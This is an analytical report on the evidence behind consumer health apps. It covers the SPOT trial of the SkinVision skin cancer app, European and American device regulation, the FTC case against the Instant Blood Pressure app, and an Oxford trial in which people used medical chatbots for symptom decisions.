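*The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, a preprint posted in November 2025, reports the trial's first-year results. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, also presented them at a European congress in 2026, where she said the team had been "a bit flabbergasted", according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* (2026). The table combines the preprint's figures with the melanoma rates from the congress.

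| Result after 12 months | Offered the app | Not offered it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% (305 people) | 2.3% (171 people) | 0.10 |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
| Claim for a benign skin lesion | 3.9% (443 people) | 2.6% (198 people) | below 0.001 |
| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 | below 0.001 |

For every 1,000 people offered the app, about four more were diagnosed with skin cancer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one fewer to eight or nine more per 1,000 (−0.07 to 0.85 percentage points). About 12 more people per 1,000 had a claim for a benign lesion, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The app group also had more surgical procedures.

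The cancer result is sensitive to small changes in the count. Wakkee's (2025) slides, *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen?*, dated about two weeks after the preprint, list 304 people with skin cancer in the app group and 180 in the control group, with a p-value of 0.28. The control count is nine higher than in the preprint, which is enough to make a suggestive difference look like chance. Neither version shows a statistically significant increase.

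Squamous cell carcinoma had the largest relative difference between the groups of any cancer type in Wakkee's slides. It occurred in 0.45% of the app group and 0.28% of the control group (p = 0.07). Basal cell carcinoma was about equally common in both groups, at 2.0% and 1.9%.

The app group's care cost €16 more per person, or 34%. Oosterhoff and colleagues attribute the increase to the price of the app and to biopsies and excisions of benign lesions. They had planned to report the cost per additional skin cancer detected but did not, because the groups' cancer rates did not differ significantly. Dividing €16 by the observed difference gives about €4,100, but this figure is only illustrative, since the true difference could be zero.

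A survey of 1,953 people within a Dutch randomised trial, apparently SPOT, asked what they would pay for different kinds of skin check. The median was €5 for AI alone, €20 for AI with a remote dermatologist and €50 for seeing a dermatologist in person, according to European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input*. Some people gave low answers because they believed healthcare should be free, so the €5 median does not only reflect how useful people thought the app was.

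### How the two studies compare

| | Insurer study | SPOT trial |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | People who used the app and people who did not | People offered the app and people not offered it |
| What decided the group | The customers' own choice | Chance |
| How researchers counted cancers | Insurance claims | Tissue diagnoses, with claims counted separately |
| (Pre)malignant claims | 6.0% against 4.6% | 7.1% against 6.6% |
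| Benign claims | 5.9% against 1.7% | 3.9% against 2.6% |
| Average cost | €65 against €43 | €63 against €47 |

App users in the insurer study were 3.5 times as likely as non-users to have a claim for a benign skin lesion. In the trial, offering people the app raised the rate by a factor of only about 1.5. The smaller effect is consistent with much of the earlier difference coming from the kind of person who downloads the app. But the trial still found a clear increase, so self-selection cannot explain all of the difference, and access to the app does lead to more care for harmless lesions.

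The increase in (pre)malignant claims was also smaller in the trial. In the insurer study, users had 1.3 times the odds of such a claim. The trial counts in Wakkee's slides (810 of 11,473 people against 494 of 7,536) give an odds ratio of 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.96 to 1.22. This interval excludes 1.3, but the insurer study's ratio is for people who used the app, while the trial's is for everyone who was offered it, including people who never opened it.

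### How many people in the trial used the app?

The preprint's abstract, Wakkee's slides and the congress report do not give the number of participants who never opened the app. Anyone who never opened it could not benefit, so including them would dilute its measured effect.

If the offer changes nothing for people who ignore it, the effect on actual users is the measured difference divided by the share who used the app. The next table applies this to three invented shares.

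| Share of the app group that used it | Additional people with skin cancer per 1,000 users | Additional people with a benign claim per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 12 |
| 50% | 8 | 25 |
| 25% | 16 | 49 |

Low use could therefore hide a worthwhile effect on cancer detection and explain why the two studies' results differed. If about a quarter of the group used the app, a 30% increase in (pre)malignant claims among users would be an increase of about 8% across the whole group, close to what the trial found.

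Dilution from low use does not improve the balance between benefit and burden, however. At every level of use, there are about three additional people with a benign claim for each additional person with skin cancer. Low use also makes a real benefit harder to detect, but a result of zero is still not evidence of a benefit.

European Medical Journal reports that 79.4% of survey respondents had previously used an app, but does not specify which kind. Even if that meant SkinVision, the figure may overstate how many people used it, because only 17% of those invited completed the survey, and people who had ignored the app were probably less likely to reply.

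An insurer deciding whether to offer the app needs the average effect across everyone offered it, because some of its customers will ignore the offer too. The trial has not yet provided the effect among people who used the app, which someone deciding whether to use it would need.

### Was the control group alerted to skin cancer?

Wakkee mainly attributes the lack of benefit to what her slides call "activation bias". All participants knew the study was about skin lesions, and according to MDedge, they were told to see their general practitioner about any lesion that worried them. This may have prompted people in the control group to see a doctor. If so, doctors found cancers in that group earlier than they otherwise would have, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

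In support, the researchers cite the 207,090 customers who did not respond to the invitation. During the year, 2.5% of them had a claim for a (pre)malignant lesion, compared with 6.9% of participants, a ratio of 2.8.

That comparison shows that participants were unusual, but not that the trial made them so. People who already had a suspicious spot had more reason to join a skin cancer study, and Oosterhoff and colleagues think the trial mainly attracted people who were worried about their skin and might already have had cancer. Participants may also have been older. Self-selection could produce a high cancer rate in both groups even if nobody in the control group changed their behaviour.

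The insurer probably holds data that could distinguish the two explanations. If the trial alerted people, the control group's claims should have jumped soon after they joined. If it attracted people who already saw dermatologists often, their claims should have been high in earlier years too. A third group, chosen at random and never invited, would have settled the question more directly.

Activation is still plausible, and it would make the trial a poor test of an app against no intervention. But it would not justify paying for the app. If an invitation and a reminder to see a doctor about worrying moles led to the detection of nearly as many cancers, with fewer benign claims and at lower cost, an insurer could send its customers the reminder instead. Activation also does not explain why the app group had more benign claims, since the control group received the same prompt.

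### Too few cancers to be sure

Wakkee also cautioned that the trial had few cancers, according to MDedge. Her slides show only 31 people with melanoma in the app group and 24 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.45, so offering the app could have halved melanoma diagnoses or raised them by almost half.

Researchers would need a much larger trial to find a modest effect. If the app raised melanoma diagnoses by a fifth, from 0.30% to 0.36% of people in a year, they would need about 143,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is more people in total than DSW invited.

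The trial was more informative about all skin cancers together. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.64 percentage points, from 2.3% to about 2.9%, so it would probably have detected a large effect of the offer but could easily have missed a small one. The higher number of benign claims is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Early detection or overdiagnosis?

Even a clear increase in skin cancer diagnoses would not have shown that the app helped people, because some of the extra cases could have been overdiagnosed, meaning the cancers were real but would never have caused harm during the person's life. A doctor can correct a false alarm, but an overdiagnosed cancer looks like any other under the microscope. The patient therefore has surgery and a scar, and the case appears in the statistics as a success.

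Some reports on these studies blur the distinction between overdiagnosis and false alarms. The phrase "unnecessary care due to overdiagnosis" appears in the preprint, but the trial's clearest harm was additional care for benign lesions, which mostly means false alarms and worry. The app group had no more melanomas than the control group, so there was no sign of melanoma overdiagnosis. The insurer study gives more reason for concern about overdiagnosis because its additional findings included actinic keratoses, whose early detection Smak Gregoor and colleagues call less clinically relevant.

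Researchers can distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis by following both groups for longer. If the app finds cancers early, the control group should catch up in diagnoses as its cancers grow and cause symptoms. If the app finds harmless cancers, the app group should continue to have more diagnoses. But the SPOT plan gave the control group free access to the app after the first year. This is fair to participants and probably helped recruitment, but it spoils the comparison, because the control group could then catch up even if the app was finding harmless cancers.

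A useful app should also shift diagnoses towards thinner, earlier tumours. In Wakkee's slides, the median Breslow thickness (how deep a melanoma has grown into the skin) was 0.5 mm in the app group and 0.65 mm in the control group (p = 0.55). With 55 melanomas, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Oosterhoff and colleagues report that tumour stage was also similar, and conclude that there is no adequate evidence of a health benefit for the general population. That conclusion is fair, but the results don't show that the app has no effect on stage.

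The trial cannot show whether the app affects deaths. At a five-year survival of around 94%, the 55 melanomas would lead to about three deaths in five years across both groups, far too few to compare the groups. Oosterhoff and colleagues found no study of whether such apps reduce deaths or illness from skin cancer in the general population.

SkinVision tells Dutch readers that early recognition contributes to cost-effective treatment, but both Dutch studies found higher costs in the first year, and neither followed people long enough to count the late cases avoided. The argument still has some force, because Oosterhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that treating melanoma at stage IV, when it has spread to distant parts of the body, costs more than 25 times as much as treating it at the earliest stages. Avoiding a few late cases could therefore pay for many needless biopsies.

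### The second phase and the continuing rollout

No journal appears to have published the trial by December 2026, and the investigators do not seem to have reported results from its second phase. They had planned to follow both groups for two years after their access ended.

According to the register entry, the researchers plan to link app users to the national pathology database and look for melanomas that the app missed, up to two years after use. This analysis could be more valuable than the cancer counts, because SkinVision's own accuracy study lacked such follow-up for most users with reassuring results. It will depend on matching each melanoma to the spot the person photographed.

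Until then, the investigators advise against offering the app in its current form to the whole population. They suggest it may work better for people at high risk, among whom a larger share of warnings would be correct. There is little evidence for this. In the insurer study, the 885 users who had already had a skin cancer or precursor had fewer skin cancer claims than their matched controls (odds ratio 0.83). They also had fewer claims for unrelated skin conditions, so they may have needed or sought less care. Wakkee's slides describe a randomised trial of another technology, three-dimensional whole-body photography, in high-risk patients. The photographed group had more benign lesions removed or biopsied (average 2.0 per person against 1.4) and fewer melanomas diagnosed (24 against 43).

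Another possibility is to offer the app only to people who already want to see a general practitioner about a spot, as in the AIM HIGH pilot. The pilot asked patients what they would do after a low-risk rating. Wakkee's team is now recruiting general practices for a study of what people actually do.

Dutch insurers that together cover about 8.8 million people have offered SkinVision without waiting for these answers, although Oosterhoff and colleagues found no public figures on how many use it. They also report that doctors noticed more consultations during the SPOT trial, even though the researchers had introduced the app in stages. ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen* reports that nearly 3,000 Dutch general practitioners can now add SkinVision's check to their patient record systems.

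## Market approval: self-certification in Europe, a required trial in the United States

SkinVision already had a CE mark when Dutch insurers began offering it. The mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union requirements, but for years the law did not require anyone outside the company to check the evidence for the app's accuracy. In the United States, SkinVision is still preparing the trial it needs for approval.

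### Class I under the old directive

European law divides medical devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of Class I devices normally declare compliance themselves. For Class IIa and above, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices) must take part, as BSI's *Cracking the code* (2025) explains.

Until May 2021, the 1993 Directive 93/42/EEC set the device classes. Its rules for diagnostic equipment dealt mainly with machines that send energy into the body or monitor vital functions such as breathing. An app that rated a photograph fitted none of those rules, so it fell into Class I by default. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* notes that plasters and reading glasses are in the same class.

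A Class I manufacturer still had to evaluate its clinical evidence and keep the evaluation on file. But nobody outside the company had to read it before the product went on sale, so TeleSkin's skinScan could have a CE mark without a published accuracy study. Matin and Dinnes complained in 2021 that app developers "self-certify", according to a summary in *Recent Advances in AI-Driven Mobile Health Enhancing Healthcare*.

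Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, also thought the class was too low. NICE's *Regulatory information*, part of a 2022 briefing, lists SkinVision and another melanoma tool, nomela, as Class I devices under the directive. The MHRA told NICE that both should be in Class IIa because a missed diagnosis poses a moderate risk. It had not reported any safety issues with them.

### What the Medical Device Regulation changed

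The Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) replaced the directive in May 2021. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

A missed melanoma can kill, and a false alarm can lead to an excision, so a literal reading of Rule 11 could put a melanoma app in Class IIb or III. But the class depends on the purpose the manufacturer claims for the device. SkinVision says its app gives a "risk indication" and not a diagnosis, which probably helps explain why it is in Class IIa. The British company Skin Analytics offers its tool DERM for automated decisions as well as for supporting clinicians (*DERM Instructions for Use*, 2026), and DERM is in Class III. DermaSensor (2026) announced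 a Class IIb mark for a handheld device that shines light on a lesion.

| Class | Who checks the device before sale | Skin cancer tools |
|---|---|---|
| I | The manufacturer | SkinVision and nomela in 2022 |
| IIa | A notified body | SkinVision (announced August 2025) |
| IIb | A notified body | DermaSensor (announced June 2026) |
| III | A notified body, with the most detailed review | DERM (announced February 2025) |

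When an app moves up from Class I, the main change is that a notified body reviews the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer must show that the evidence supports the app's claimed purpose. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity and does not require a randomised trial. The manufacturer must also keep collecting clinical data after the app goes on sale and, for Class IIa, update a safety report at least every two years.

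These rules applied to existing apps only after a transition period. A Class I device that the rules moved to a higher class could stay on sale under its old declaration until May 2024. In 2023 the European Union extended the deadline to the end of 2028 for manufacturers that applied to a notified body in time. An app could therefore keep a self-declared mark for more than seven years after the new regulation took effect, as long as the company made no significant change to its design or purpose.

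### SkinVision's move to Class IIa

SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2019) state that the app complies with the old directive. The *Instructions for Use* (2022) refer to the new regulation, although NICE still listed the app as Class I under the directive that year. Both may be right, because devices declared compliant under the directive had to meet some of the new requirements during the transition, including those on monitoring after sale. But a customer reading the 2022 instructions could easily have assumed that a notified body had reviewed the app.

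SkinVision (2025) announced the Class IIa certification on 5 August 2025. The certificate may be considerably older, since SkinVision's *Instructions for Use*, dated 29 August 2024, already list a CE mark with a notified body's reference number.

The company called Class IIa "the highest medical device standard", but it is the second lowest of the four classes. It also said independent experts had confirmed consistent performance across phone types and lighting conditions. In the Rotterdam hospital test, the app had missed more cancers on Android than on the iPhone. Newer software may have closed that gap, but the announcement gives no figures to check this against.

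### Looking for the study behind the 89%

In June 2026 SkinVision (2026) claimed "clinically validated accuracy" of over 90% sensitivity and 89% specificity. The company's instructions for users show how its claims have changed:

| Date of instructions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Studies cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 87–95% | 70–80% "for clearly benign lesions" | The Rotterdam test and Udrea's study |
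| August 2024 | "Accuracy" above 90% | Not given | None |
| March 2026 | Above 90% | 89% among SkinVision's users | None |

The 2023 figures can be traced, but SkinVision's *Instructions for use* (2023) describe the lower one, 70%, incorrectly. That figure was the Rotterdam specificity for all harmless lesions, including those that looked suspicious.

No published study appears to report the 89% figure, and none of the titles on SkinVision's *Publications and clinical evidence* page obviously matches it. On its *For Healthcare Professionals* page, the company lists 91–96% sensitivity and 89% specificity as "Model Performance", again without citing a study. The same page gives the overall sensitivity from the Rotterdam test, but gives the specificity for the harmless controls alone (80.1%) instead of the overall 70.4%.

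SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026) say that the company measured the 89% on its own users. A high figure is more plausible in that group because many spots people photograph at home are plainly harmless. But the instructions do not explain how the company established that those spots were harmless. For the company's 2018 data, researchers relied on a dermatologist's view of the photograph.

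Other figures in the June announcement allow a rough check. Among Dutch primary care users in early 2026, 80% received a low-risk rating, and 24% of those with a high-risk rating reported a confirmed skin cancer. If 1,000 people each checked one spot and the remaining 200 all received a high-risk rating, 48 of the warnings were for cancer and 152 were not. At 90% sensitivity, there would be about 53 cancers in total, and specificity would be about 84%. For specificity to reach 89% with the same number of warnings, about half of the people warned would need to have cancer.

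The company described these results as consistent with its validation data, but they are only loosely consistent. They do not disprove the 89% figure, because some of the 152 people may not yet have had a diagnosis and the data are self-reported.

SkinVision has also narrowed the range of skin types for which it recommends the app. In 2023 it told users not to photograph spots on the two darkest skin types, V and VI. By August 2024 it also advised against using the app on type IV, "due to camera limitations". The company lists a study of types IV to VI as planned for 2025 to 2027. Until that study has results, the advertised accuracy does not apply to people with these skin types.

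The 2026 instructions also claim that the app "helps to identify more cases of skin cancer" than standard care. The SPOT trial found no statistically significant increase.

### The American route

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, also uses Classes I to III, but they do not correspond to the European classes. In 2022 the FDA asked an advisory panel whether to move skin lesion analysers from Class III to Class II. According to the FDA, Class II devices must meet special controls, which can include performance tests and monitoring after sale, and most need clearance before they can be sold.

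On 16 March 2026 SkinVision (2026) announced an agreement with Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to run a "pivotal trial" that the FDA requires. A pivotal trial is the main study a regulator uses to judge a product. The trial is to evaluate the app's performance and intended use, but the announcement does not give the number of participants, the outcomes, the reference standard, a start date or a registry number, so it is not yet clear whether people will photograph their own moles at home or whether researchers will follow up spots rated low risk. The announcement discloses that Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

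Even a registered trial may produce nothing. *At-Home Dermoscopy Artificial Intelligence*, an American study sponsored by the OHSU Knight Cancer Institute, ended after enrolling one participant.

No consumer skin cancer app appears to have FDA authorisation as of December 2026. DermaSensor (2026) says its product, which is for clinicians, is the only automated skin cancer device using light or images currently available. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 to help doctors decide whether to refer patients with lesions they already find suspicious.

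DermaSensor's main study included 1,579 lesions from 1,005 people, according to Innolitics' *DEN230008*, a copy of the FDA record. Sensitivity was 95.5%, but specificity was 20.7%, so the device raised a false alarm for about four in five harmless lesions. DermaSensor says the FDA requires at least 90% sensitivity for melanoma. The agency evidently accepted many false alarms in exchange for high sensitivity, which is easier to justify when a doctor makes the final decision.

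The same device had a specificity of 61% in a smaller study in which patients chose the lesions. This is another example of the spectrum effect. Mayo's choice of lesions could therefore change SkinVision's result as much as a better algorithm would.

The FDA's requirements have not kept untested apps from the public. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers tested ten publicly available apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None met the researchers' benchmarks for both detecting worrying lesions and ruling out harmless ones. One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. Even allowing for chance, its true sensitivity for melanomas like these is unlikely to exceed about 17%.

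### What NICE concluded

NICE's 2022 briefing *Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma* (MIB311) covers SkinVision, DERM, nomela and Moleanalyzer pro, which reads magnified images. NICE found no randomised trials and too few prospective studies in the settings and populations the tools were meant for. None of the 14 studies it summarised reported outcomes that matter to patients, such as earlier treatment. Its expert advisers called the tools innovative but pointed to significant gaps in the evidence.

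NICE also wrote that several studies had found the technologies at least as good as an examination with a dermatoscope. That describes some results for systems that read magnified images, but not those for SkinVision, which had done worse than dermatologists in Munich.

According to the briefing, only 12 of the 275 cancers and precursors in the Rotterdam test were melanomas, and six of those were in situ. NICE considered these too few to estimate melanoma detection reliably.

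Such a briefing summarises evidence without recommending for or against a product. In May 2025 NICE went further with DERM and conditionally recommended it for patients whom a doctor has already referred urgently, while the health service gathers more evidence. NICE does not appear to have issued similar guidance on any app that people use at home.

### What the public can see after an app goes on sale

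SkinVision's instructions ask users to report serious incidents to the company and to their national authority. The legal definition includes anything that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health, so a missed melanoma could qualify. But to report it, the user has to learn that the spot was cancer, remember the earlier low-risk rating and know that a report is possible. So the absence of reported safety issues in 2022 is weak evidence that the app had missed few cancers.

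The manufacturer of a Class IIa device submits its periodic safety report to the notified body but does not have to publish it. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for Class III devices and implants. For SkinVision, the public has to rely on academic studies and whatever the company releases.

SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* concerns an independent study at Ghent University Hospital, which measured a sensitivity of 83% with data from 2021 to 2023. The company reports more than 600,000 checks in the Netherlands in 2025, and more than 100,000 in Belgium with "hundreds" of confirmed cancers. It does not say how many cancers the app missed.

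Much more information is available about DERM. The poster *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in ordinary hospital referral pathways, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma, the two common carcinomas and premalignant lesions ranged from 94.6% to 98.1%. Every confidence interval was less than two percentage points wide, compared with more than eight for SkinVision in Rotterdam.

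Everyone who wrote the poster was affiliated with Skin Analytics, so the results still need independent confirmation. Hospitals can track patients more easily than an app company can, but a cancer that DERM misses will enter the data only if a clinician checks the lesion anyway or the patient returns. Skin Analytics (2026) reports that DERM has assessed more than 230,000 patients and detected more than 20,000 cancers, all confirmed by pathologists, but the cancer total does not include those DERM missed.

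Medical Brief's *First AI skin cancer detector approved in Europe* (2025) reports that DERM is 99.8% accurate at ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. This seems to be the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, which is naturally high when most lesions are harmless. In Freeman and colleagues' example of 1,000 adults, an app that missed four of 30 melanomas would still score 99.5% on this measure.

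The DERM record is also weaker evidence about DERM Zero, the phone version that Skin Analytics launched in June 2026. Hospitals photograph lesions through a dermatoscope for DERM, while DERM Zero uses an ordinary phone camera. The company says DERM Zero makes the same decisions without the extra equipment, but that claim needs its own test because the phone images contain less detail.

### Which version did anyone approve?

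SkinVision used the label "Version 6.0" in its instructions of April 2019, June 2022 and February 2023. The device identifier in its 2026 instructions still includes "6.0". Over those years the advertised specificity rose from 70–80% to 89%, and the company says it retrains the algorithm continuously. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the version label whether the algorithm in a published study is the one on a patient's phone.

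This lets SkinVision answer any unfavourable study by saying that the software has since improved, as it did after the Munich test. It replied to the Ghent result by citing "several model updates" since 2023 and recent validations, which it did not identify. The reply may be correct, but the company still displays the Rotterdam figures, which are older than those updates.

DERM's version numbers are more informative, because a doctor can see from them that the software has changed, though not whether it has become more accurate. Version 3.0 was current when NICE assessed the evidence on DERM, and Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (2025) cover version 4.

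Regulators do not want to require a new clinical trial for every small update, because that would discourage companies from fixing faults. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. Regulators could similarly require consumer app companies to run each new version on the same private set of biopsied lesions and publish the sensitivity and specificity. This would show whether an update had made the algorithm worse, although it would not measure how people use the app.

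### Stricter approval and the cost of delay

Freeman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the CE marking process did not adequately protect the public from the risks of these apps. The later move to Class IIa partly addresses their criticism, since a notified body must now review the evidence. The lack of transparency they criticized remains, because outsiders cannot see what the notified body accepted.

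If an app really led to earlier melanoma diagnoses, delaying it for several years of extra testing could also lead to avoidable deaths. Medical Brief reports that Europe has about 30 dermatologists per million people and that 11% of urgent British skin cancer cases wait more than a month for an assessment. Even Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues, who are among the apps' strongest critics, wrote in *AI phone apps for skin cancer* (2020) that such apps can empower people to assess their own risk.

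The shortage of dermatologists is a weaker argument for home apps than it appears, because someone with a high-risk rating still needs an appointment. If nearly all of the 600,000 Dutch checks in 2025 were of harmless spots, a specificity of 89% would mean about 66,000 false alarms, and one of 80% about 120,000. SkinVision's dermatologists would correct some of them, and not everyone would see a doctor. Still, the 89% figure comes from an unpublished study, and if the true specificity is closer to 80%, the Netherlands alone could have tens of thousands more false alarms a year.

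The argument is stronger for a tool like DERM, which hospitals use on patients who are already waiting. If it clears harmless lesions safely, it frees appointments. NICE's conditional recommendation is a reasonable compromise there, because patients get access while the health service collects the missing evidence. Regulators could offer home apps similar temporary access, provided companies link users' ratings to cancer registries and publish how many cancers each version missed.

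## A blood pressure app and medical chatbots: the gap outside dermatology

High blood pressure is much easier to study than melanoma because it is common and a cuff can check an app's reading within minutes. If melanoma apps fell short of their claims only because skin cancer is hard to study, a blood pressure app's results should match its claims.

### How Instant Blood Pressure took a reading

Aura Labs, a California company also known as AuraLife, began selling the Instant Blood Pressure app in June 2014 for $3.99 or $4.99. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), users entered their sex, age, height and weight, then put a finger over the phone's rear camera and light and held the bottom of the phone against the left side of the chest. The app displayed their systolic and diastolic pressures, the pressures in the arteries when the heart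 beats and when it rests.

Part of this method is sound, because skin changes colour slightly with each pulse of blood and a phone camera can count the changes. Estimating blood pressure from a pulse is much harder, and *User experience of instant blood pressure* (Plante, O’Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reports that Aura Labs never revealed how its app did it. The app still sold more than 148,000 copies and spent 156 days among the 50 most downloaded apps on iTunes. It left the store in July 2015, for reasons that remain unclear.

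### The test against a cuff

Timothy Plante and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested the app in August and September 2015 and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2016. They analysed data from 85 adults at five clinics. The average age was 57, and about half had a history of high blood pressure. Each participant had two readings from the app and two from a validated arm cuff, with the order of the devices randomised.

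The app's systolic readings differed from the cuff's by an average of 12.4 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), and its diastolic readings by 10.1. When the cuff showed high blood pressure (140/90 or more), the app missed it 78% of the time, a sensitivity of 22%.

*Auralife Instant Blood Pressure App in Measuring Resting Heart Rate* (Plante, 2018), a second paper from the same test, helps explain the misses. The table combines figures from both papers. The cuff averages cover all 85 participants, and the app averages cover the 81 people in the study's survey.

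| | Cuff | App |
|---|---|---|
| Average systolic pressure (standard deviation) | 126 (17) | 125 (12) |
| Average diastolic pressure (standard deviation) | 70 (11) | 77 (6) |
| Systolic variation explained by age, sex, height and weight | 12% | 66% |
| Diastolic variation explained by age, sex, height and weight | 12% | 82% |

The app seems to have based much of its reading on what users typed in, so two people of the same age, sex and build would tend to get similar readings, even if one had dangerously high blood pressure. Its average systolic reading was almost exactly right, but only because underestimates for some people offset overestimates for others.

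Telling every participant "126/70" would have been about as accurate as using the app. If the cuff readings followed a bell curve, the average errors would have been about 14 mm Hg systolic and 9 mm Hg diastolic.

The app also failed to produce a reading in 23 of 170 attempts, and seven people got no reading at all. The average error excludes these failures, just as a melanoma app's sensitivity often excludes photographs the app could not evaluate.

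### The maker's objections

Aura Labs' chief executive, Ryan Archdeacon, and two colleagues argued in a letter to the journal that the test procedure might have disturbed participants' circulation. Plante replied that the app's pulse readings differed from the standard device's by an average of only 2.8 beats per minute, which would be surprising if the procedure had disturbed circulation. This is indirect evidence, since blood pressure can change while the pulse stays steady. But disturbed circulation would not explain why the app's blood pressure readings followed age and body size so closely.

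The accurate pulse reading may also have misled users. The app showed it together with the blood pressure reading, so someone who checked their pulse against a watch would have found the app correct and had more reason to trust the blood pressure reading.

Archdeacon also said that the app was not a medical device and was not designed to measure pressures above 158/99, Lincoln Daily News reported. That limit might excuse a reading of 158 for someone whose systolic pressure was 170, but not a reading below 140.

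### The case against Aura Labs

In December 2016 the FTC announced a settlement with Aura Labs and Archdeacon over claims that the app was as accurate as a cuff and could replace one. The commissioners approved it 3–0. The agency had a stronger case than it did against MelApp and Mole Detective, because it alleged that studies showed the readings were wrong, not only that the sellers lacked evidence. The advertisements also compared the app to a cuff, which answered Ohlhausen's earlier question, "Accurate compared to what?"

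By the time the test results were published, the app's website carried a warning that the app was no substitute for a cuff and was "for recreational use only", according to HealthDay's *Smartphone Blood-Pressure App Often Wrong, Study Finds*. The advertisements in the complaint date from April 2015, when the app was still on sale. It is unclear whether buyers saw this warning then.

The complaint also covered reviews. Archdeacon had called the app "a breakthrough for blood pressure monitoring" in Apple's App Store without disclosing who he was, and relatives of a co-founder had endorsed it on the company's website. The settlement barred unsupported health claims and imposed a judgment of $595,945.27, close to the app's total sales, but suspended it because the defendants could not pay. The company and Archdeacon disputed the FTC's findings, according to Health Data Management's *Blood pressure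 app vendor settles with FTC*.

Honest reviews would not have warned buyers either. Plante and colleagues surveyed the 81 participants after they had used the app but before they learned the cuff's results. Three quarters enjoyed using the app, and 52% thought it was accurate. People whose reading was well above their own guess enjoyed the app less than people whose reading was close to their guess, but the two groups were about equally likely to think the app was accurate.

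The researchers suggest that falsely reassuring readings helped the app sell. Their survey supports this only in part, because people whose readings were lower than expected did not enjoy the app more. But the survey does show why the app's four-star average was weak evidence of its accuracy. People who owned a cuff would have had little need for the app, and without one, users could not tell that a reading was wrong.

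### Chatbots alone and chatbots with users

Instant Blood Pressure measured inaccurately, and any comparison with a cuff would have shown this. Medical chatbots are harder to assess because the software can do well when tested on its own and still leave the user with a wrong answer.

Many people now use chatbots as others use melanoma apps, before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

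The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well this works. The researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They first gave the scenarios to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and assigned them either to use one of the models or to rely on their usual resources, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do about it. The results below come from Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

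| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The second row matters more to a patient than the striking fall from 94.9% to about a third, and communication explains fewer of the errors there. Even with the full scenario, the models alone chose the wrong course of action about 44% of the time, compared with about 56% for users. Better conversations might therefore have greatly improved the diagnoses without correcting much of the bad advice.

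### Where the information was lost

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely and found problems both in what people told the chatbots and in how the chatbots responded. Some people left out important details or gave wrong ones. In one scenario, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and got the correct advice to go to hospital. The other reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and got advice to lie down in a dark room.

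The second participant had not really left anything out, because a patient cannot be expected to know that doctors treat a "worst ever" headache as a warning sign. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache compared with earlier ones.

Users also had trouble with the chatbots' replies, which often mixed good and bad suggestions that users struggled to tell apart. Some misunderstood the advice or ignored it, according to AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). *CARE-Bench* gives an example of a reply that would be hard to act on even without a medical error. A chatbot answered a question about dizziness by recommending self-care, describing when to seek urgent help and asking for more information, all in one reply.

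Users of melanoma apps make mistakes too, but these apps control their input more tightly than chatbots do. They can reject a blurred photograph, whereas a chatbot may answer an incomplete description in as confident a tone as a complete one. Melanoma apps also usually give one rating, which leaves users less to interpret.

Participants in the trial read about symptoms they did not have, so they could not check how their own necks felt when a chatbot asked. Someone in pain might describe it better or be too frightened to describe it well. The trial also used only ten scenarios, and a different mix of easy and hard ones would have changed the percentages.

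### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The three models in the trial are now old. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out whether the models' successors help users more, testing the new models both alone and with members of the public using them. More recent studies each leave out part of this comparison.

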